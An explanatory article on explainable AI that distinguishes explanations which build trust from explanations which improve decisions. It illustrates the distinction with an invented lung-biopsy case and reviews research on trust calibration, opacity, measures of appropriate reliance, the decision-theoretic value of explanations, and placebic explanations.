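# Explanations for Trust and Explanations for Decisions in AI

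## Two purposes of explaining an AI system

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system produced a particular output, meant for the people who use it, oversee it or are affected by its results. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops ways to produce these accounts. Interest in such explanations predates modern machine learning. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) reviewed 217 studies of software that gives advice and traced the idea back to expert systems, programs that reasoned from explicit rules, often about medical decisions. These programs could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, and researchers saw the printout as a way to make people trust the advice. But non-experts often found the chains hard to follow, and in many cases the printout served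 only to debug the software.

Nunes and Jannach also observe that an explanation can help users make better decisions or can persuade them to make one particular choice. A trust-supporting explanation mainly makes a person more willing to rely on a system, whether or not the system is right in a given case. A decision-supporting explanation helps a person weigh the options, including rejecting the system's advice, and choose better among them.

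### A doctor, a risk score and a biopsy

An invented case shows the difference. A chest physician is examining the CT scan of a 61-year-old man with a nodule, a small round spot, in his right lung. Most such nodules are harmless, but a few are early cancers. She can order a biopsy, in which a needle takes a tissue sample and may collapse the lung. Or she can repeat the scan in three months, which is safe if the nodule is harmless but gives a cancer time to grow. Her hospital has an AI system that reads scans and returns a risk score. This man's score is 30 per cent, above the hospital's threshold of 10 per cent, so the system recommends a single action, a biopsy. Whether 30 per cent is high enough to justify a biopsy depends on how much worse she and her patient think a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy.

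Suppose the screen also shows a coloured map of the scan, bright red over the nodule, with a note that the system was right in 94 per cent of its test cases. The doctor feels more comfortable ordering the biopsy. But she already knew where the nodule was, and the map could have looked the same if the score had been wrong. The test record is a fair reason to take the system seriously in general, but she can't tell from it whether the system is right about this man.

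Now suppose the screen instead shows that the score rests mostly on the nodule's growth, from 5 millimetres a year ago to 8 millimetres today, that its smooth edge counts against cancer, and that without the growth the score would have been 6 per cent. She opens last year's scan to check the growth and finds that the 5-millimetre measurement belongs to a different nodule. The one in question already measured 8 millimetres, so it has not grown. She books the repeat scan instead of a biopsy. If the old scan had confirmed the growth, the same explanation would have given her a better reason for the biopsy than the score alone did.

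The two screens affect her decision differently, but the format matters less than it may seem. A coloured map highlighting a rib would have warned her that something was wrong. A sentence about growth would have misled her if growth had not driven the score. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output.

An explanation that reassures a doctor can be useful. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, notes that researchers cite the lack of explanations as a reason doctors distrust and don't use diagnostic aids, even those shown to reduce error. If a doctor ignores a system that is better at diagnosis than she is, an explanation that gets her to follow it will help her patients on average. But it will also encourage her to follow the system when its score is wrong.

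### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "she trusts the system" can describe how the doctor feels, what she does, or what the system deserves. Automation researchers distinguish these meanings, largely following Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on trust between people as well as between people and machines. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust is therefore relevant only when something can go wrong for her. Reliance is a behaviour, which in the biopsy case means following the recommendation. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives almost the same example, a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions.

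Lee and See had a practical reason for insisting on the distinction. Other definitions, including the most widely used one at the time, described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some authors equated it with the resulting behaviour. Lee and See instead borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may be confident enough in her own skill to do without it. The doctor might follow a score she distrusts because she fears blame if she overrides it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

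Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. The older literature on automation calls these misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They admit that treating reliance as yes-or-no is a simplification, since people often rely on a machine only partly. The simplification does little harm for a biopsy, which the doctor either orders or does not.

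Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines it relative to a "contract", a specific behaviour that the user expects. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The contract has to be stated, and it holds within a context. For example, a system may keep the contract "estimate cancer risk accurately" for patients who resemble those in its training data but break it for patients with a rare condition. On this account, people can trust a system that is not trustworthy or fail to trust one that is.

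The same paper calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by measuring a user's trust, making the model worse (or better), and measuring again. If her trust does not change, something other than the model's ability caused it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface, and they cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Trust based on the red map over the nodule would probably fail this test, since a much worse model could colour the same spot. Trust can be unwarranted even when the model happens to be good and does not let the user down.

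Getting the overall amount of trust right is not enough, however. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities calibration, and they set beside it specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component or aspect of the system. A doctor may trust a system exactly as much as its average record merits and still follow it in the wrong cases. Jacovi and colleagues make a related point with a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin. Suppose, to put figures on it, that the model is right for 90 per cent of patients in one half of the population and for 10 per cent in the other half. Its overall accuracy is

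0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

An explanation that reveals which half a patient belongs to lets the user follow the model in the half where it does well and do the opposite in the half where it does badly. She is then right in

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9

of cases, although the model itself has not improved at all. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really a matter of having available the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. That is a demanding standard, and it comes close to describing what a decision-supporting explanation has to supply. A reassuring explanation can raise or lower trust across the board without supplying any of it.

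### Opacity, in AI and elsewhere

The doctor would need no separate explanation if she could see for herself how the system arrived at 30 per cent. A system is opaque when the people who use or oversee it cannot follow how it reaches its outputs. Most later discussion of opacity starts from an account by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, as quoted by Creel, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. The definition is also strict, because a process is opaque to someone who does not know even one relevant element.

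By that standard, a good deal of the world is opaque. A post on the group blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people recognised opaque processes in nature, in society and in their own minds long before computers. For a very long time, "sympathy" was a name for mechanisms whose beginning and end were visible but whose workings were not. Much of what happens in a person's own brain is opaque too. For example, an experienced physician may find a nodule worrying but be unable to say why.

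In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems: secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. The company that sells the risk score may keep its method secret. If the company publishes the code, the doctor may lack the training to read it. Even an engineer with full access and every relevant skill may be unable to follow the computation because, in Burrell's words, quoted by Creel, "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" does not match "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Disclosure deals with secrecy and training deals with lack of expertise, but neither does much about complexity. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) goes further and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limits of the person examining the system.

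Complexity does not require machine learning. Human programmers write most of a climate model. They join sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and adjust the whole model each time they add a part. Joining the sub-models requires kludges, which are local fixes that make the model run but have no basis in theory. Creel, drawing on the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, describes how kludges accumulate until even competent programmers cannot state the procedure the whole model carries out, although nobody has hidden anything from them.

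Creel proposes asking which level of a system someone needs to see. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, which programmers can write in many ways. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. The levels are to some extent independent, so a person can have one kind of transparency without the others. In the biopsy case, the error was in the data of a single run, which included a measurement taken from the wrong nodule. Checking the input exposed the error, which even perfect knowledge of the algorithm would not have done.

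Humphreys and Creel disagree about what to do when full transparency is impossible. Humphreys concluded in 2004 that computational science must then stop insisting on it and improve its models by trial and error, treating the link between model and result as a black box. Creel agrees that a system's record of success matters but finds the conclusion premature, because partial transparency is often available and useful. In much of science, no independent calculation exists to check a result against, and access to the process can then help catch artifacts, which are unwanted results caused by a fault in the computation. She reports that some physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, worry about such artifacts in deep learning. Their detectors register some 600 million collision events a second and keep about 100, and a learned filter would discard the rest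 for reasons that no one could reconstruct.

### The common forms of explanation

Most explanations of AI outputs take one of a few forms, nearly all of which appear in a table compiled by Jacovi and colleagues. Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For images, the scores are often shown as a saliency map, like the red patch over the nodule. An explanation by example shows similar cases, perhaps three earlier patients with nodules of the same size and their biopsy results. A contrastive explanation says why the system gave this output rather than a named alternative, such as why it recommended a biopsy rather than a repeat scan. A counterfactual explanation says what change in the input would have changed the output, for example that the score would have been 6 per cent if the nodule had not grown. Written reasons are explanations in ordinary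 prose, now usually produced by a language model, a system trained to produce text. They can be convincing whether or not they describe how the output was produced.

All of these can accompany a recommendation or appear without one, as in evaluative AI, which sets out evidence for and against each option and may leave the choice entirely to the user.

### Books, promotion and satisfaction

Researchers first tested the distinction between persuading people and helping them choose directly in experiments on recommender systems, where the stakes are much lower. These systems suggest films, books or products, and many use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the ratings of people who have liked similar things. In an early study, Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues compared explanations for such systems and found that a histogram of these "neighbours'" ratings did well at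 getting users to accept a recommendation. The study measured success by acceptance, not by whether users went on to like what they had accepted.

In 2005 Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney, of the University of Texas at Austin, took up that question in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*. Promotion meant convincing the user to take the item, and satisfaction meant helping her judge correctly how much she would like it. Their system recommended books and could explain a recommendation in three styles. It could show the neighbour histogram, list keywords from the book's description that matched the user's tastes, or show which of the user's earlier ratings had most influenced the recommendation.

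Participants first rated some books they knew, which gave the system a basis for its recommendations. It then chose a book for them, hid the title and author, and showed only an explanation, which they used to guess how they would rate the book on a scale from one to five. They did this for each style of explanation. Afterwards they found out what the book was, read about it on Amazon, and rated it again. Bilgic and Mooney compared the two ratings using the difference *d* = *e* − *a*, where *e* is the rating based on the explanation and *a* is the later, better-informed one. If *d* is above zero on average, the explanations led participants to overrate the books, and if it is below zero, to underrate them. Because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, Bilgic and Mooney also looked at the spread of *d* and the correlation between *e* and *a*.

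The histogram, which had done well at winning acceptance, led people to overestimate the books. Guesses based on the keywords or on the user's own past ratings were closer on average to the later ratings. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) summarises the finding: the histogram persuaded users to accept recommendations but did not help them make better choices. Bilgic and Mooney also argued that people who choose poorly because of an explanation soon lose confidence in the system, so promotion undermines the trust it was meant to build. That seems plausible for books, since readers can tell within a chapter or two that they are disappointed, but it is less obviously true in medicine, where a doctor who wrongly waits may not learn of the mistake for a year.

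One limit of the experiment is that participants only read about the books, so the "actual" rating was a second, better-informed estimate. Another is that the right rating for a book depends on the reader's taste, whereas a nodule is cancerous or not regardless of what the doctor thinks. Later research kept the experiment's design, which compares a judgement made with the explanation to a better standard obtained without it.

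Nunes and colleagues used the protocol again with 30 participants, who assessed service providers, some from a table of reputation scores and some from short written arguments about why a provider had earned its score. The arguments contained only part of the information in the table, but participants evaluated the providers equally well from them. Arguments that brought out information implicit in the scoring model were also less persuasive than the scores. Participants still preferred the table, which the researchers attributed to the explanations being in prose. The sample was small, but a designer who had asked these participants only which display they liked would have chosen the table, which was more persuasive but did not make their evaluations more accurate.

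## How to measure whether an explanation improves a decision

To find out whether an explanation improves people's decisions, a researcher has to compare those decisions with the right answers. When a task has only two options, such as a doctor judging whether a nodule is cancerous, the researcher can use simple arithmetic to work out what to look for.

### Following right advice and wrong advice

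Suppose an AI system is right with probability *a*. A person follows it at rate *r* when it is right and at rate *w* when it is wrong. She can reach the right answer by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, because with two options the rejection of one is the choice of the other. Her accuracy is therefore

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

If a system is right in 80 per cent of cases and a person follows 70 per cent of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong, she is right in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 of cases. If an explanation reassures her, so that she follows 90 per cent of both right and wrong recommendations, her accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. A more discriminating explanation might lead her to follow 90 per cent of the right recommendations but only 40 per cent of the wrong ones.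 She would then be right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 of cases, which is more often than the system alone.

Reassurance can never achieve that. If a person follows right and wrong advice at the same rate *f*, the formula becomes

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *f*.

For any system that does better than chance, accuracy increases with *f* and reaches its maximum, *a*, when she follows every recommendation. With *a* = 0.8, each ten-point increase in *f* adds six points of accuracy. At the maximum she contributes nothing, so the hospital could let the system decide without her.

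To beat the system, her accuracy must exceed *a*. Subtracting *a* × *r* from both sides of that inequality gives

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*) > *a* × (1 − *r*).

The left side is the share of all cases in which she corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which she spoils a right answer. With the discriminating explanation, she corrects errors in 12 per cent of cases and spoils right answers in 8 per cent, so she beats the system by four points. The condition gets harder to meet as systems improve. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, she has to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right advice. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, she has to do so at more than nineteen times the rate. If she rejects one in ten of the better system's right recommendations, she spoils 9.5 cases in every hundred. The system makes only five errors in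 a hundred, so she would do worse than the system even if she corrected all of them.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows that we learn little about the accuracy of a person's decisions from how often she follows an AI system. If the system is right in seven cases out of ten and she follows it in seven, her accuracy can be 100, 80, 60 or 40 per cent, depending on whether her three rejections catch three errors, two, one or none. If she follows it in less than 2*a* − 1 of cases, where *a* is the system's accuracy, she cannot beat it, however well she chooses which answers to reject, because she must reject too many right ones. For a system with 80 per cent accuracy, this minimum rate of following is 60 per cent.

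Accuracy alone can also mislead. The table below adds an explanation that exposes some of the system's errors but also makes the person somewhat warier of its right answers. The last column shows what would happen if the system's accuracy fell to 60 per cent on a harder group of patients and people kept following it at the same rates.

| | *r* | *w* | Accuracy if the system is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the system is right 60% of the time |
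|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Reassuring explanation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Explanation that exposes some errors | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Explanation that exposes more errors | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

A study that reported only accuracy would rate the two middle explanations equal at 0.74. But their error recovery, the share of wrong recommendations that people replace with the right answer, differs greatly. In a two-option task it equals 1 − *w*, so it is 10 per cent with the reassuring explanation and 50 per cent with the other. (With more than two options it is lower than 1 − *w*, since a person can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one.)

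*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice drawn from several kinds of data and found a pattern close to reassurance. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single fused recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the researchers warn against reading the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart.

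### When mistakes have different costs

Accuracy treats a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equally bad, which few patients would. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start instead from a decision task. It consists of the actions open to a person, the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each state, and a utility function that scores every action in every state. One of their examples is a biopsy, which they score as follows:

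- a biopsy when the disease is present: 1
- a biopsy when the disease is absent: 0
- no biopsy: ε, a constant between 0 and 1

If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, while waiting has a utility of ε. A biopsy is therefore the better choice when *p* > ε. The hospital in the earlier example used a threshold of 10 per cent, which corresponds to ε = 0.1, so a biopsy is justified at a risk of 30 per cent but not at 6 per cent.

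Waiting can score ε whether or not the patient has cancer because only the differences between the actions' scores affect the choice. If cancer is present, a biopsy scores 1 − ε more than waiting, and if it is absent, waiting scores ε more than a biopsy. Setting ε at 0.1 therefore means judging a missed cancer to be nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

Guo and colleagues measure the worth of a piece of information by imagining an ideal reasoner who receives it. This reasoner knows how often each signal accompanies each state, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The value of information is the difference

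Δ = *R* − *R*₀,

where *R* is the reasoner's expected utility with the signal and *R*₀ is the best it can do from the prior probabilities alone.

Suppose that 20 per cent of patients with nodules like this one have cancer, and that ε is 0.1. Without last year's scans, the ideal reasoner orders a biopsy for everyone, which yields 0.2. Now suppose the scans divide the patients into two equal groups with cancer risks of 36 and 4 per cent. The reasoner orders biopsies only for the high-risk group and obtains 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.23, so the scans are worth 0.03. If the risks were 28 and 12 per cent, the scans would be worth nothing, because both risks exceed the 10 per cent threshold and the reasoner would still order a biopsy for everyone. But a doctor with a threshold of 20 per cent would gain 0.04 from the same scans.

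Information can change what a doctor believes without improving her decisions. Whether it improves them depends on her threshold for acting, which can vary between patients. Guo and colleagues note that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. When the relative seriousness of different errors is disputed, they suggest calculating the value of information across the full range of thresholds and reporting the lowest result.

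### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

The same framework yields a result about explanations in general. Let *X* stand for the features of a case, *Ŷ* for the system's prediction and *Z* for an explanation that a program computes from the two. Guo and colleagues prove that

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

An ideal reasoner who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. If the features include everything the system used, the reasoner gains nothing from the prediction either.

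The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If someone can produce one signal from another without looking at the true state, the derived signal cannot be more useful than the original. The explanation is a fixed function of *X* and *Ŷ*, so a reasoner who has both and can compute instantly could reconstruct it, and adding it cannot raise the reasoner's score. Adding it cannot lower the score either, because the reasoner is free to ignore it.

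The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the reasoner has all the inputs. A doctor may not, so an explanation that mentions a blood test she has never seen could still inform her. The second is that the reasoner knows how every pattern in those inputs relates to the disease, which no doctor does. The doctor with the lung patient had access to last year's scan, and an ideal reasoner would have noticed at once that one of the measurements came from a different nodule, but she noticed only because the explanation prompted her to look.

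Anyone who offers an explanation of this kind therefore assumes that people fall short of ideal reasoning in a way the explanation can correct. Guo and colleagues describe two such shortfalls. A misinformed person gets only a noisy version of the information in the features, as a tired radiologist might from a crowded scan. An explanation can help if it is easier to interpret than the features. A misoptimising person has the right beliefs but chooses erratically. An explanation can help her estimate how likely the prediction is to be right, and so how much weight to give it.

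Either kind of help requires some prior knowledge. A person who knows neither how scans relate to cancer nor how often the system is right has no basis for judging a highlighted region. Only an explanation that directly gave her information about the state, such as the probability that this prediction is correct, could help her.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues use these pieces to define three quantities that a researcher can estimate in turn. The *theoretic value* is *R*(*X*) − *R*₀, the amount an ideal reasoner gains from having the features as well as the prior. It is the most that any explanation could add by helping people use the features better. It does not depend on the explanation, so a researcher can calculate it before designing one and drop the task if there is little to gain.

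Their medical demonstration used hospital records and chest X-rays, with ε set at 0.5 for illustration. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They then asked how much of this value an ideal reasoner could obtain from the explanation without the features. Explanations by example carried more information than LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature attribution methods, but all of them carried much less than the features. The biopsy was hypothetical, because the disease in these data was cardiac dysfunction, which the researchers inferred from blood tests.

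The *human-complementary value* accounts for what people already know. The researcher collects their decisions without the explanation, gives those decisions to the ideal reasoner as a signal, and subtracts the resulting score from *R*(*X*). The difference is the part of the possible gain that human judgement has not captured. This method does not penalise people for a consistent bias, because the ideal reasoner can correct for it. If a doctor orders too many biopsies, for example, her choices still carry information about which patients worry her. In the medical data the complementary value was again about 0.12, which suggests that the human decisions had captured very little. However, Guo and colleagues simulated those decisions by applying a rule to written radiology reports, rather than collecting them from doctors.

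People may also know something the system does not, as when a doctor has examined the patient. A ceiling calculated from the features alone is then too low, so the researchers calculate it from the features and the human decisions together.

The *behavioural value* of an explanation is the difference in average utility between people who receive a case and prediction with the explanation and people who receive them without it, ideally after random assignment. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value only if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the prior. In that case, the experimenters could have improved decisions by telling participants the base rate.

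### Two reanalysed experiments and a model audit

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Heatmaps that highlighted the words most important to the model raised accuracy by 0.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13). Showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11), and highlighting words at random raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

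Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is deceptive, and Guo and colleagues offer no specific reason for the gain. The highlights may have made the advice look better founded, so that participants followed it more often, which raises accuracy when a system is usually right. Or the coloured words may have made participants read more carefully. Without the random condition, researchers would have credited the whole gain of 0.10 to the content of the real heatmaps. Accuracy with real and random heatmaps differed by only 0.03, and the two intervals overlap.

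In the second experiment, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Some saw an explanation for the label the model predicted, some for both labels, and some for one or both depending on the model's confidence. Others saw explanations by human experts. The comparison group saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Relative to that group, accuracy changed by 0.00 to 0.01 for book reviews and by −0.02 to 0.00 for beer reviews. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained, and argue that a pilot without explanations would have been enough to predict the disappointing result. That is plausible, but they already knew the outcome. Forecasting the results of new experiments would be a stronger test.

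The measured differences in behaviour are also more reliable than the calculated ceilings on performance. Every review is a unique text, so a reasoner who learned naively from the data would match each one to its label and appear perfect. The researchers therefore group similar texts and calculate the ceiling from the groups. They acknowledge that this ceiling is a guaranteed limit on human performance only if participants also see the grouped version. Participants in both original experiments read the actual reviews, so the ceilings are not guaranteed limits on their performance.

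In the third demonstration, on auditing AI models, Guo and colleagues trained two language models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. The task was to decide which model had produced a given sample of output. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Each explanation listed the one to five most important features, with a short description of each. The theoretic measure rose until the list reached three features and then levelled off. The behavioural value was 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five.

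A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human judges and also wrote the feature descriptions. It made slightly better use of longer lists but left most of the available information unused. The experiment did not test whether human auditors would do the same.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Most studies report whether people relied on the advice appropriately instead of calculating utilities, and researchers define appropriate reliance in several ways. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition that people rely appropriately when they agree with right recommendations and disagree with wrong ones. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) uses this as a measure and points out that it amounts to decision accuracy. In a two-option task, this measure is the formula at the start of this section, so reassurance alone can raise "appropriate reliance" from 0.62 to 0.74. Reporting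 the rates of overreliance (*w*) and underreliance (1 − *r*) separately avoids that problem.

Those rates still do not show whether the advice made any difference. If a doctor and a system both recommend a biopsy, she may have followed the system or simply reached the same conclusion. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask each participant to answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

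- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the right answer.

Each runs from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on both. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set out how the two approaches classify the eight possible outcomes:

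| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Judged by advice and final answer | Judged by Schemmer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
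| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four uncounted rows because nobody can tell whom a person relied on when she and the system agreed, and they regard the correction of a shared error as collaboration rather than reliance. This omission matters for a doctor because a shared error may be the most dangerous kind, since no disagreement alerts her to it. The doctor in the biopsy example may have been in this position. If the nodule had worried her from the start, she and the system would have agreed on a biopsy, and her discovery of the wrong measurement would count towards neither ratio.

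RAIR and RSR can leave out most cases. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the system is right in 80 and the doctor, on her own, in 70. Both are right in 60, only the system is right in 20, only the doctor is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. RAIR uses the 20 cases where only the system is right, and RSR uses the 10 where only the doctor is right, so the two ratios ignore the other 70, including half of the system's 20 errors. If an explanation helped the doctor correct five of the ten shared errors, her accuracy would rise by five points and her error recovery by 25 points, but RAIR and RSR would not change.

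Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half received only the system's advice, and the other half also saw the words that had most influenced it. RAIR was 29.59 per cent without the highlights and 38.87 per cent with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). RSR was 71.87 per cent without them and 69.45 per cent with them, not a significant difference. Average trust, which participants reported in a questionnaire, was almost identical in the two groups.

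The researchers conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the advice, because RSR would otherwise have fallen significantly. That inference is weaker than it sounds because, judging by their test statistic, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in RSR of about ten points to a rise of about five. A ten-point fall would be as large as the gain in RAIR.

They selected the reviews so that exactly half of the advice was wrong, which allows a better check. When *a* = 0.5, the accuracy formula reduces to 0.5 + 0.5 × (*r* − *w*). Following right and wrong advice more often by the same amount then has no effect on accuracy, so any improvement has to come from better discrimination between the two. Final accuracy was 53.94 per cent without highlights and 56.30 per cent with them, which implies that the gap between *r* and *w* was about 8 points without highlights and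 13 with them. The direction is encouraging, but the difference in final accuracy was not significant.

RAIR and RSR also depend on the kind of mistakes a system makes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two AI systems in turn. One system was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other mostly on dengue cases. The researchers picked 30 right and 30 wrong recommendations from each, so the advice was equally accurate. With the balanced system, average RAIR was 0.55 and RSR was 0.58. With the unbalanced one, they were 0.12 and 0.75. Participants seem to have noticed that the unbalanced system diagnosed a rare disease far too often, and dismissed its advice even when it was right. The difference in RAIR is more than four times what Schemmer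 and colleagues found for highlights, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. If a researcher tests two explanations on two different systems, differences in the results may come from the systems rather than the explanations.

An earlier paper by Guo, Hullman and two colleagues, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), separates how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. It compares each participant with an ideal chooser who follows the system in the same number of disagreements but picks the ones where following it helps most. If the participant does worse than this chooser, the difference comes from following the system in the wrong cases. Signal detection theory similarly separates a person's general readiness to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. The 2024 benchmark also counts reliance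 only where the person and the system differ, so it too leaves out cases where they agree.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported decision accuracy, 13 overreliance, 8 underreliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR. Two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that labels all eight outcomes, including those where the person and the system agree from the start. Twenty of the 22 studies relied on laypeople or crowd workers, which limits how far the results apply to doctors.

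Asking people for a first answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to that answer, and that in many workplaces the recommendation appears before anyone has formed a view. Researchers can avoid this step by randomly assigning people to see the recommendation either alone or with an explanation, then comparing *r*, *w* and error recovery between the groups. The comparison also includes cases where people would have made the same error as the system on their own.

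The comparison group must see the recommendation too, or researchers may credit the explanation with the recommendation's effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) addresses this by revealing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision, so researchers can see what each changes. It also recommends judging such support by objective performance and error recovery, not only by people's reported confidence or trust.

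## How explanations make people comfortable relying on AI

An explanation can lead a person to follow advice more often without helping her judge it any better. When a system gives a reason for its recommendation, she may take the presence of the reason, or how easily it reads, as a sign that the system is competent. Her confidence then rises, and she follows more of the advice, wrong as well as right. In the biopsy case, a line such as "biopsy recommended because imaging findings indicate elevated risk" might be enough to have this effect, even though it only restates the score and gives the doctor nothing that would lead her to the mistaken measurement. Most experiments test only one or two steps in this process at a time.

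### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers can separate the effect of having a reason from the effect of its content by offering a reason that has no content. They call such explanations placebic, after the placebo pill.

The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, with Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. A member of their team approached people at a photocopier and asked to use it first. Some people heard a genuine reason, some heard no reason, and some heard only that the person needed to make copies, which is true of anyone at a photocopier. People readily accepted this empty reason when the favour was small, but were harder to satisfy when it was larger. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), Langer's team proposed that people notice when a reason is missing but examine a reason's content carefully only when something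 prompts them to.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software that recommends healthy choices. Users rated the system as more trustworthy when its recommendation came with a real explanation, and an empty explanation raised their ratings just as much. The experiment measured reported trust, so it did not show whether anyone would have acted on that trust.

Later results are mixed. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another study they describe, by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations raised trust only when participants thought a person had written them. In a third, by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw meaningful heatmaps differed in confidence from people who saw meaningless ones. The last two results suggest that people don't accept just any explanation.

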